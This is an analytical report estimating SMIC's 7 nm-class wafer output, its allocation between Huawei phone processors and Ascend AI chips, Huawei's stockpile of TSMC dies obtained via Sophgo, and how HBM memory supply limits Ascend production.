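Changing the assumed price of older wafers by $100 changes the estimate by 7,000 to 12,000 wafers per month, and the right price is unclear from SMIC's history. In 2021, when SMIC made few 7 nm-class chips, its revenue was about $807 per wafer shipped. During the 2022 chip shortage, it was $1,025. That is more than the average for all wafers in the third quarter of 2026, so using it as the price of older wafers would imply that SMIC made no advanced wafers.

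Recent price rises make the choice harder. Phoenix calculates that the average price per wafer in the third quarter was about 11% higher than a year earlier. Roughly 12,000 extra advanced wafers per month could explain the increase, but so could higher prices for wafers made on older processes. James reports that SMIC raised wafer prices in the summer of 2026. In *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, 付 and 王 (2026) of the Chinese broker Everbright Securities write that SMIC's management expects higher prices and a richer product mix to supply about half of its revenue growth in the fourth quarter.

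Still, the accounts fit the lower published estimates of SMIC's output more easily than the higher ones. If SMIC sold 20,000 advanced wafers per month at $10,000 each, its other wafers brought in an average of $848, which is close to the 2021 figure. If it sold 45,000 per month at the same price, the others averaged $626. If it sold 45,000 per month at $15,000 each, the others averaged $378, which is hard to believe for a company whose lines are nearly full.

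### How wafers could escape the ceiling

The main weakness of this argument is the price it assumes. If SMIC charged Huawei $5,000 per wafer, 45,000 advanced wafers per month would fit comfortably in the accounts, with SMIC's other wafers averaging $873 each. A company pursuing national goals might well sell at a loss if someone else covered the loss.

The subsidies that SMIC discloses are too small to do this. Its annual report shows $223 million of government funding for 2025, or about $930 per wafer if SMIC spent it all on 20,000 advanced wafers per month. But support can take other forms. Minority shareholders put $1.23 billion into SMIC's part-owned subsidiaries in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If these investors were willing to accept poor returns, they would in effect be subsidising the wafers, and the accounts would show only a capital contribution.

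SMIC could also sell to related companies at artificial prices. It states that it made no related-party sales to its five largest customers in 2025, which rules this out for those customers. SMIC could still have charged a low price to an unrelated customer that the government wanted to help.

An estimate based on revenue also misses wafers that SMIC made but did not sell. In 2025 SMIC produced about 430,000 more wafers than it sold, in 200 mm equivalents, which it attributed to building inventory in advance. That is nearly 16,000 wafers per month in 300 mm equivalents. Most of these wafers probably held ordinary chips, but if a quarter were 7 nm-class, the estimate would miss about 4,000 advanced wafers per month.

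Finally, SMIC's revenue leaves out factories that it does not control. Its accounts include all of a subsidiary's sales, but only a share of the profit of an "associate", a company that SMIC influences but does not control. SMIC put $126 million into associates in all of 2025, then $958 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.31 billion in the third. It did not name the recipients of the latest payment. Some of its associates are investment funds, so the money may have nothing to do with manufacturing. If an associate did run an advanced plant, SMIC's revenue, capacity and utilisation figures would all leave out that plant's wafers.

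### What utilisation says about the advanced lines

The advanced lines are a small part of the total behind the utilisation rate that SMIC reports, so they could be half idle while the company as a whole looked busy. If no other line runs above 100%, the lowest possible figure for the advanced lines is

minimum advanced utilisation = 1 − (1 − company utilisation) ÷ advanced share of capacity

SMIC's overall utilization was 93.7% in the second quarter. If it had 45,000 wafers per month of advanced capacity, or 9.2% of its total, those lines could have been running at anywhere from 32% to 100%. If it had 20,000, they could have been running at anywhere from 0% to 100%.

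This weakens the earlier objection to *Nikkei*'s figure of under 20,000 wafers per month. That objection applied SMIC's company-wide utilisation rate to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 wafers per month of advanced capacity. But the company-wide rate, which was 93.1% in the first quarter of 2026, is also consistent with advanced output of only 20,000 if the rest of SMIC ran at 98%.

The third-quarter figure of 97.3% is more informative because it leaves less room for idle machines. Advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers per month must then have run at 70% or more, producing at least 32,000. This minimum holds only if SMIC counts the new lines in its published capacity. It may not yet count some installed machines, since it refers in its August filing to speeding up the "qualification of newly added capacity".

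The rise in utilisation probably came from older lines. According to Ma, SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited the unexpectedly strong quarter to controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, which combine analogue, digital and power circuits. The BCD projects in SMIC's annual report use 90 nm or older processes. 付 and 王 say that SMIC moved capacity from phone and consumer chips to such products.

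### The largest customer

SMIC also reports what share of its revenue comes from its largest customers, without naming them. In 2025 the largest accounted for 8.0% and the top five for 35.8%. These figures are some evidence against the view that Huawei buys most of SMIC's advanced wafers.

Eight per cent of 2025 revenue is $746 million. That would pay for 6,200 advanced wafers per month at $10,000 per wafer, or 4,100 at $15,000. Huawei probably needs more than that for its phones alone. At the 330 working Kirin 9020 dies per wafer calculated earlier, 40 million phones a year would take about 10,000 wafers per month. Adding Morgan Stanley's 2025 figure of 7,000 for AI chips brings the total to 17,000. Huawei could have bought that many for $746 million only if each wafer cost less than $3,700.

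Huawei may have paid very low prices, or its volumes may be smaller than outsiders think. It could also buy through several companies that SMIC counts as separate customers. Sanctions give both sides a reason to do this. The top five customers together spent $3.34 billion, enough for 28,000 advanced wafers per month at $10,000 each. The customer figures don't show which explanation is right, but an estimate that assumes large volumes, normal prices and Huawei buying as a single customer contradicts SMIC's audited accounts.

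### Morgan Stanley's model

Most estimates of allocation start from the wafers that go into AI chips. The best-known figures, from Morgan Stanley as relayed by Zafar, are 7,000 wafers per month in 2025 and 18,000 by 2027, mainly for Huawei's Ascend series. If total advanced output is 20,000 to 50,000 wafers per month, 7,000 is 14–35% of it.

The model's other numbers suggest that 7,000 was a rate for the end of the year rather than an average. A full year at that rate would be 84,000 wafers, which at 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield would give 1.97 million working 910B dies, worth RMB98 billion at the quoted RMB50,000 each. But the forecast for 2025 was RMB58.5 billion, if the article's "million" should be "billion". That corresponds to 1.17 million chips, exactly the number that 50,000 wafers would yield. The average for the year would then be about 4,200 wafers per month, and multiplying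 7,000 by twelve would overestimate Ascend output by two-thirds.

The 2027 figures are harder to reconcile. A year at 18,000 wafers per month, with 39 two-die 910Cs per wafer and a 70% yield, would produce 5.9 million 910Cs. At RMB110,000 each, they would be worth about RMB650 billion, nearly five times Morgan Stanley's forecast of RMB136 billion. The bank may have expected much lower prices or a steep rise late in the year, but the article does not include enough detail about the model to tell.

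Zafar describes these sums as SMIC's earnings, which cannot be right. RMB58.5 billion is about $8 billion, or 87% of SMIC's 2025 revenue from all customers. The prices must be for finished chips, so most of the money would go to Huawei and its other suppliers. The forecasts also changed a lot between versions. Morgan Stanley cut its 2025 forecast by 60%, from RMB146 billion (again reading millions as billions).

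### Huawei's 43% and Cambricon's 11%

*华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column published on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) on 5 July 2026, gives the most specific division of SMIC's advanced capacity. It assigns Huawei 15,000 wafers per month on N+2, or 43%, under a five-year contract. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, gets 3,000–4,000, or 9–11%, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head gets 5–8%. It assigns the rest to the other designers.

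These percentages imply a total of about 35,000 wafers per month, but the column says SMIC is dividing up 70,000, its target for the end of 2026. Huawei's 15,000 would be only 21% of 70,000. Elsewhere the column lists Cambricon with a 14% share and a further 30,000 wafers per month of "7 nm+" capacity, which would be almost as much as the implied total.

The 43% is best treated as one writer's guess, because the column names no source for the split. The column also advises investors to watch for new names among the top five customers listed in SMIC's quarterly reports, but the results for the second quarter of 2026 contain no such list. Liang and Li published their commentary on SMIC's capacity four days after the column and gave the same count of fifteen competing chipmakers, so the two pieces may share an origin.

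The column's account of how SMIC chooses among customers is more useful, though equally unsourced. It argues that national priorities, state shareholders and the local governments that co-fund SMIC's plants matter more than price. Huawei comes first because it helped to develop N+2, and Cambricon benefits from its ties to Beijing. If that is right, a government could order SMIC to change the allocation, and outsiders would see no price signal beforehand.

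Cambricon's plans allow a rough check of its share. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to ship about 500,000 AI accelerators in 2026. To reach that target from 3,000–4,000 wafers per month, it would need 10 to 14 working chips per wafer. At a 20% yield, a wafer gives 16 working dies the size of the 910B's. The share and the target are therefore compatible if Cambricon's chips each use one die of about that size. TrendForce doubted that SMIC had the capacity, since Cambricon was competing for N+2 with Huawei, T-Head, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, and the designers Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX.

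### Phones against AI chips

The column doesn't make clear whether Huawei's 15,000 wafers include phone processors. If all 15,000 went to Ascend dies at 16 per wafer, they would supply 1.44 million 910Cs a year before packaging losses. If phones took 10,000, the remaining 5,000 would supply 480,000, a third as many.

Each phone uses a small fraction of a wafer, but Huawei sells a lot of phones. One wafer makes about 330 phone processors or eight 910Cs, so making a million fewer phones would free enough wafers for about 24,000 910Cs. Newer phones may need more silicon. At the same defect density, the two stacked dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro take about 5,100 wafers per million phones, compared with 3,000 for the Kirin 9020, even if no stacks are lost in bonding.

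SMIC's revenue from phone chips, about $440 million in the third quarter of 2026, also sets a limit. At $10,000 per wafer, the processors for 40 million phones a year would cost Huawei about $300 million a quarter, leaving little for SMIC's other phone chips. At $15,000 they would cost $455 million, more than the whole category. Either Huawei pays less than $15,000 per wafer, or it uses fewer wafers for phones, or SMIC books some of the processor revenue in another category.

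### What ten points of allocation are worth

The next table shows how many more 910Cs Huawei could make in a year if ten percentage points of SMIC's advanced wafers moved to Ascend. It uses the 16 and 32 usable dies per wafer estimated earlier and does not account for packaging losses or memory shortages.

| Total advanced wafers per month | Wafers moved per year | Extra 910Cs at 20% yield | Extra 910Cs at 40% yield |
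|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 24,000 | 192,000 | 384,000 |
| 35,000 | 42,000 | 336,000 | 672,000 |
| 50,000 | 60,000 | 480,000 | 960,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that 800,000 Ascend chips were produced in 2025, so ten percentage points of the allocation could represent anywhere from a quarter of that number to more than all of it. The published evidence is not precise enough to establish the allocation even to within ten points. Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers alone gives shares that differ by up to 21 points, depending on the total used.

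Such a shift would be hard to see from outside, because SMIC would need no new scanners or buildings, and its revenue would barely change if it charged the same for both kinds of wafer. The best place to look would be the products that lost wafers. At a total of 35,000 wafers per month, moving ten percentage points of the wafers away from phones would leave Huawei with almost 14 million fewer processors a year, which phone-market analysts would probably notice once any stockpile ran out. Taking the same share from several smaller AI chip designers would be much harder to detect, since those companies already blame their low shipments on a lack of capacity.

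## Separating SMIC's dies from the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

TSMC made many of the dies in the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025, and possibly nearly all of them. An estimator therefore can't avoid the allocation problem by counting those chips and working back to the wafers SMIC must have used. Huawei obtained two to three million TSMC dies in breach of US export controls and was still building new AI chips with them in 2025.

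### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

US rules have kept TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020, so Huawei used an intermediary. Anonymous sources in Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* (April 2025) said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered a chip from TSMC that matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. CSIS refers to "shell companies" in the plural, so Huawei may have used other intermediaries too.

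Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TechSpot accepts that TSMC could not have known the dies would go to Huawei, but says TSMC should have been suspicious when a small company known mainly for its links to mining hardware ordered a complex, expensive AI chip.

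Outsiders also missed TSMC's role in the 910B. An early Tom's Hardware article on photographs of the chip's die reported a belief that SMIC had made it on N+1. The die was considerably larger than that of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, but either a move to a less dense Chinese process or a new design made at TSMC would explain the difference. TechInsights found a TSMC die when it analysed a 910B in 2024. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC later dated that analysis to October and said it had halted production and sales of the chip since then.

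That same month, Fortune (2024) cited a report that the US Commerce Department had begun investigating TSMC's work for Huawei. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. On 15 January, the Commerce Department announced the "Foundry Rule", which limits advanced chip production to a list of approved companies. CSIS warned that a company on the list might be tempted to buy chips for Huawei.

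Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but Reuters had described only a possible settlement.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. The three figures are consistent because CSIS's is a minimum, but they may not be independent, since the public accounts don't explain how anyone counted the dies.

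The $500 million purchase provides a rough check on the figure of 2.9 million dies. At 80 gross dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill about 36,000 wafers, which works out to $13,800 per wafer. If the 2.9 million includes only working dies and TSMC's yield was 70% (an assumption), Huawei received about 52,000 wafers at $9,700 per wafer. Both prices are plausible, though the second is closer to the commonly quoted price of TSMC's 7 nm wafers.

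The difference matters because Huawei can't use broken dies. If the 2.9 million includes them, a 70% yield leaves only about 2 million working dies. But in April, Patel and colleagues calculated that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which would use every die and leave none for losses.

The reported fine adds little to this. The maximum fine is 200% of the sales, and 200% of $500 million is $1 billion, so one figure may come from the other. Fines are also a poor guide to volume. Tom's Hardware notes that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, or 27% of the sales, for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of drives.

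### The die balance

To find out how many dies SMIC supplied, an estimator has to subtract TSMC's dies from the total:

**dies from SMIC = units × dies per unit ÷ packaging yield − stockpiled dies used**

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, the finished units contain

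507,000 + 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 = 1.97 million dies

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If that rate applied to both products, Huawei needed 2.62 million dies. Epoch AI assumes 80%, which gives 2.46 million.

The table subtracts a stockpile of 2.0 or 2.9 million working dies, on the assumption that Huawei used TSMC's dies first. The fourth row counts half of the 2024 units as 910Cs, the largest share consistent with "mostly 910Bs". The last row uses Epoch AI's own counts of 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which cover only late 2024 and 2025.

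| Units | Packaging yield | Dies needed | From SMIC if the stockpile was 2.0 million | From SMIC if it was 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2024–25 | 100% | 1.97 million | 0 | 0 |
| Same | 80% | 2.46 million | 460,000 | 0 |
| Same | 75% | 2.62 million | 620,000 | 0 |
| Same, more 910Cs in 2024 | 75% | 2.96 million | 960,000 | 60,000 |
| Epoch AI, late 2024–25 | 80% | 1.90 million | 0 | 0 |

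SMIC's contribution could therefore have been nothing or almost a million dies. It could also have been larger, because Huawei may not have used TSMC's dies first. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months of September 2025, so some of it may have lasted into 2026. If Huawei had used only 1.5 million TSMC dies by the end of 2025, SMIC would have had to supply 1.1 million to match the third row.

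The result is so unstable because it is a small difference between two large numbers. In the third row, with a stockpile of 2.0 million, a 10% increase in the dies needed raises SMIC's share by 42%.

At 16 working dies per wafer, 2.62 million dies would take 164,000 wafers, or 6,800 per month over the two years. Subtracting a stockpile of 2.0 million TSMC dies leaves 1,600 wafers per month, and subtracting 2.9 million leaves none. An estimator who didn't know about the stockpile would have overestimated SMIC's Ascend production at least fourfold.

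### Did SMIC make Ascend dies in volume?

The balance counts only dies that went into chips, so it leaves out dies that SMIC made and Huawei stored. SemiAnalysis believes there were many of these. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. They thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would keep Huawei from turning all of them into finished chips.

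That forecast is hard to reconcile with another in the same study. Patel and colleagues expected that, with unlimited memory, Huawei would make 1.175 million units in 2025 from all its logic dies, fewer than the 1.5 million they attributed to SMIC alone. The two forecasts would be consistent if the 1.5 million already included TSMC's dies and about a fifth of the units failed in packaging. SMIC's own production would then be much smaller than 2.5 million dies.

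At 16 working dies per wafer, the 2.5 million dies in the forecast would take 13,000 wafers per month, which is most of SMIC's 7 nm-class output if the total was 20,000. At 32 per wafer, they would take 6,500. Patel and colleagues write that only a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, so their forecast implies a yield well above 20%, a total output well above 20,000 wafers per month, or both.

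In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C chips, and SMIC few or none. The argument rests on Huawei's published plans, in which the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, has less processing power than the 910C. Huawei would have little reason to follow the 910C with a weaker chip if it could get the 910C's dies made in China.

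The 950 has less computing power than the 910C because it has less logic silicon. Published figures imply that its computing power is about 36% lower, and it has 40% less logic silicon. As discussed earlier, smaller dies make sense on a process with many defects. Huawei's choice of smaller dies suggests that SMIC would find the 910C's dies expensive to make, but SMIC may still have made some.

McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of up to 1.5 million AI chip dies and 200,000–300,000 finished chips for 2025. The September study gives 1.5 million as the number of units the dies could supply and 805,000 as the estimate of finished units. Its figure of 250,000–300,000 is the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026. The two accounts could easily seem to disagree about 2025 more than they do.

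The anonymous yield figures discussed earlier are some direct testimony that SMIC made 910B dies, because measuring a yield requires making wafers. But a few hundred wafers would be enough to measure it.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) agreed with McGuire that same month. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the US commerce secretary that it was "far from clear" China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all. The same letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that China's government was rationing SMIC's capacity to prioritise Huawei's orders. That report supports SemiAnalysis if the orders were for AI chips, but they could also have been for phones.

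### What the dismantled chips can show

Moolenaar's main evidence was physical. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples". According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier.

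Earlier that year, Patel and colleagues had written that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis and McGuire therefore agree about most of the chips finished by April 2025 and differ mainly over what SMIC made afterwards.

None of these sources gives the number of chips examined, and the strength of the finding depends on it. Suppose a share *p* of all 910Cs contain SMIC dies and a laboratory picks *n* at random. The chance that none of them contains a SMIC die is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

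**largest plausible SMIC share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The approximation is good when *n* is large. The table gives exact values and applies them to the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025.

| Chips examined, all with TSMC dies | Largest plausible SMIC share | 910Cs with SMIC dies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 412,000 |
| 5 | 45% | 294,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 169,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 62,000 |
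| 100 | 3% | 19,000 |

If five randomly chosen 910Cs all contained TSMC dies, it would be unlikely that SMIC supplied the dies for most 910Cs. Showing that SMIC supplied almost none would take a sample of about a hundred, and slicing a chip for laboratory analysis destroys it.

Real samples are also not random. A laboratory buys whatever a reseller can get, and chips from one server probably come from the same batch. If ten chips came from only two batches, and each batch used dies from a single foundry, the laboratory would effectively have two samples, and SMIC's share could be as high as 78%. Huawei might also have used the TSMC dies first, in which case chips bought early would be weak evidence about later ones. It could also send chips with SMIC dies to state customers who never resell them.

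More samples would help most if laboratories recorded when Huawei assembled each chip. Ten chips from each quarter of 2025 could show a switch from TSMC dies to SMIC dies that forty chips from a single month would not. But SemiAnalysis expects many of SMIC's dies to be in storage, and no sample of finished chips would include those.

### The Ascend 950

No laboratory appears to have published a teardown identifying SMIC as the maker of an Ascend chip's logic dies. The N+3 teardowns by SemiAnalysis and TechInsights were both of phone chips.

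The closest thing to an Ascend teardown from 2026 is a set of software tests. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed how long each core of a working Ascend 950PR took to fetch data from the same series of memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups with different patterns of delay, which is consistent with a chip that has two logic dies. But a timing test can't measure the spacing of gates or wires, so it doesn't identify which foundry made the dies.

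Shan and Patel also found many versions of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They say this is because only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. The variety doesn't show that SMIC made the dies, though it could reflect a Chinese process with a low yield. Huawei also sold the 910B in at least four versions, and every 910B that laboratories are known to have opened had a TSMC die.

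The 950's design is better evidence, because its logic dies are much smaller than the stockpiled ones, so Huawei can't have built it from the stockpile. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million 950s, which would require 2.7 million new dies at a packaging yield of 80%. If N+3 had the defect density estimated earlier for N+2, SMIC would have to start about 4,100 wafers per month to make those dies.

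Epoch AI's estimate also includes 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which need 1.1 million of the older dies. Adding the 1.9 million in the last row of the balance gives 3.0 million, only slightly more than the larger estimate of the stockpile. TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly every die for the 910Bs and 910Cs that Epoch AI counts from late 2024 to the end of 2026. If the stockpile held only 2.0 million dies, SMIC would need to supply about 1 million.

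A second intermediary supplying Huawei with TSMC dies would undermine even the estimate for the 950. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but could not verify it. By September, they believed that TSMC was making Huawei's networking chips and had made its data-centre processor on a 5 nm-class process. Neither product is an AI chip, but making them at TSMC would free capacity at SMIC. The evidence that SMIC made the 950's dies is strong, but it will remain indirect until a laboratory cuts one open.

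### Correct counts under the wrong name

McGuire dates TSMC's production of the dies to 2023 and 2024. If production started in 2023, TechInsights' analysis in October 2024 came 10 to 21 months after it began. TSMC is far easier to monitor than SMIC. It has to comply with US export controls because it depends on American technology, and the US government can investigate and fine it.

TSMC would have known how many wafers it was making for Sophgo, roughly 36,000–52,000 in total, and an inspector could have found its count accurate. But TSMC was wrong about who the customer was, and apparently also about the chip's purpose. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI chips would therefore need to examine the designs a foundry makes and trace where the dies go, as well as count its wafers.

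US rules now put more of that work on the foundries. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, a foundry can no longer rely on its customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Chip designers have to prove that their products comply, and TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers.

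## Checking chip volumes against memory supply, packaging and sales

An Ascend chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) whether SMIC or TSMC made its logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for advanced HBM. Analysts can therefore estimate how many chips Huawei finishes without data on SMIC's wafers. They estimate how much HBM Huawei has, divide by the amount in each chip and subtract packaging losses. They can also check the result against Huawei's revenue and sales targets.

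### A limit on units, not on dies

The scarcer of the two components sets the limit:

**finished units ≤ packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per unit) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per unit)**

A 910C has two logic dies and 128 GB of memory, in eight stacks of 16 GB. Suppose Huawei had 4 million working dies and 8 million stacks. The dies would be enough for 2 million chips but the memory for only 1 million, so at a packaging yield of 80% Huawei would finish 800,000. The other 2 million dies would go into storage. An analyst who worked back from the finished chips, correcting for packaging yield, would conclude that the foundries had made 2 million working dies, half the true number.

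Memory supply can therefore show that an estimate of finished chips is too high, but it can't set an upper limit on how many dies SMIC made. Stored dies remain usable, as Huawei's use of TSMC's dies shows, so a company could stockpile them for a year or two and turn them into finished chips once it had the memory.

### The imported stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls on HBM, and the deadline for full compliance. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei got all the memory and lost none in packaging.

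Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million to work out what Huawei had left at the beginning of 2026. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million stacks. By its count, Huawei made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain 6.08 million stacks, and at a packaging yield of 80% they would have used up 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs:

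(13 million × 0.8 − 6.08 million ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

Like the die balance, the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei's share of the stacks was 70%, it would have enough left for 150,000 chips, and if its share was 90%, it would have enough for 410,000. The chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 would use 9.8 million stacks, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 more. Much of the gap between this figure and Epoch AI's comes from chips made earlier in 2024, which Epoch AI does not subtract from the stockpile.

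A memory stockpile also limits total output over several years, not output in any one year. In 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, half of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate. In Epoch AI's calculation, making 310,000 fewer 910Cs by the end of 2025 would have left enough memory for 590,000 in 2026, almost exactly what Huawei planned. The total is about 900,000 either way, so memory supply can't be used to determine how many Huawei made in 2025.

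### Memory inferred from distributors' revenue

Some HBM reached China after the controls took effect. SemiAnalysis has accused CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products, of supplying it. Both publish their revenue every month, and Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate the volume:

smuggled memory in GB = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per GB

The estimate assumes a price of $15 per GB and that Huawei received 80% of the memory. On those assumptions, Huawei had enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario.

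Both inputs are uncertain. A distributor's revenue can jump because it won an ordinary customer or because memory prices rose, and the analyst has to decide what "normal" revenue would have been. The method also misses sellers that publish no accounts. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal. They believed this trade had stopped but thought there could be other sources.

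The assumed memory price matters just as much. At a packaging yield of 80%, 150,000 910Cs need 24 million GB, which implies about $450 million of unexplained revenue. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would account for only 75,000 chips. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has asked some customers to supply their own memory, and that a unit of the recent HBM3E generation now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If that unit is a 24 GB stack, the price is about $167 per GB, eleven times Epoch AI's assumption. That assumption may have been reasonable for 2025, but using it for late 2026 could greatly overestimate the volume.

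### China's own HBM

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is beginning to produce HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's wafer production for HBM is 5,000 per month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these figures as year-end rates and applies its five-month delay between memory wafer and finished chip. Together, these two adjustments cut its estimate of the chips that domestic HBM could support in 2026 by a factor of four.

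Multiplying a year-end monthly rate by 12 can overstate how many HBM wafers become chips that year. At 30,000 per month, CXMT would start 360,000 HBM wafers in a year. But if the rate rises steadily from 5,000 per month in January 2026 to 30,000 in December, CXMT would start only roughly 86,000 by the end of July, the assumed cutoff for wafers to become chips that year. Wafers started in the last five months of 2025 would add at most 25,000 if the rate never exceeded 5,000 per month that year.

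Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, plus all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese company that it assumes makes a tenth as much. That would be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 with faster memory, at 96 GB each.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two forecasts involve similar amounts of memory. Two million 16 GB stacks hold 32 million GB, and the 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's forecast need 29 million GB once packaging losses are included. This agreement only weakly supports either forecast, because Epoch AI's calculation uses SemiAnalysis's wafer figures.

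Both forecasts may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), published on 25 November 2026, reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping HBM without saying where it came from. Two days later, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Huawei would present a design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce, but presenting a design doesn't show that anyone can make it in quantity.

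### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million units.

| Chip | Units | Memory | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB, probably not HBM, possibly from CXMT | Huawei's reported shipment plan |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB of older foreign HBM | 280,000 from the remaining stockpile and 150,000 from memory smuggled in 2025 |
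| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB of domestic HBM | CXMT's and XMC's estimated output |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB of smuggled HBM | Estimate of smuggling in 2026 |

The 150,000 chips' worth of smuggled memory appears under 910Cs for 2026 because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used it in 2025 in place of stockpiled memory, which left an equal amount of the stockpile for 2026. The old stacks are the wrong size and too slow for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assigns them to the 910C.

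It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same rated computing power. A 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as almost 0.8. The 1.07 million 950s contribute about 540,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs about 340,000, for a total of 880,000. This measure leaves out memory speed and software, which also affect how much work a chip can do.

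Epoch AI points out that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is itself a reported Huawei plan. If the newspaper's figure includes those same chips, the two sources necessarily agree on that half, and the comparison tests only the estimate of the other 750,000. That estimate depends on uncertain figures for the stockpile, smuggling and CXMT's output. Downing's account casts doubt on the 950DTs with domestic memory, and without them Epoch AI's total would be 1.26 million.

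### A chip that avoided the limit

Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 if there was no smuggling, and fewer than 1 million without more foreign HBM. They ruled out the slower memory found in phones, laptops and graphics cards as a substitute because it was unsuitable for serving leading language models at scale or training them with modern methods.

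Huawei appears to have built the 950PR without HBM. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the logic dies. In a purported photograph of the package, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The chip was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of ordinary memory. Epoch AI concludes that the 950PR probably uses either something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, or a custom hybrid.

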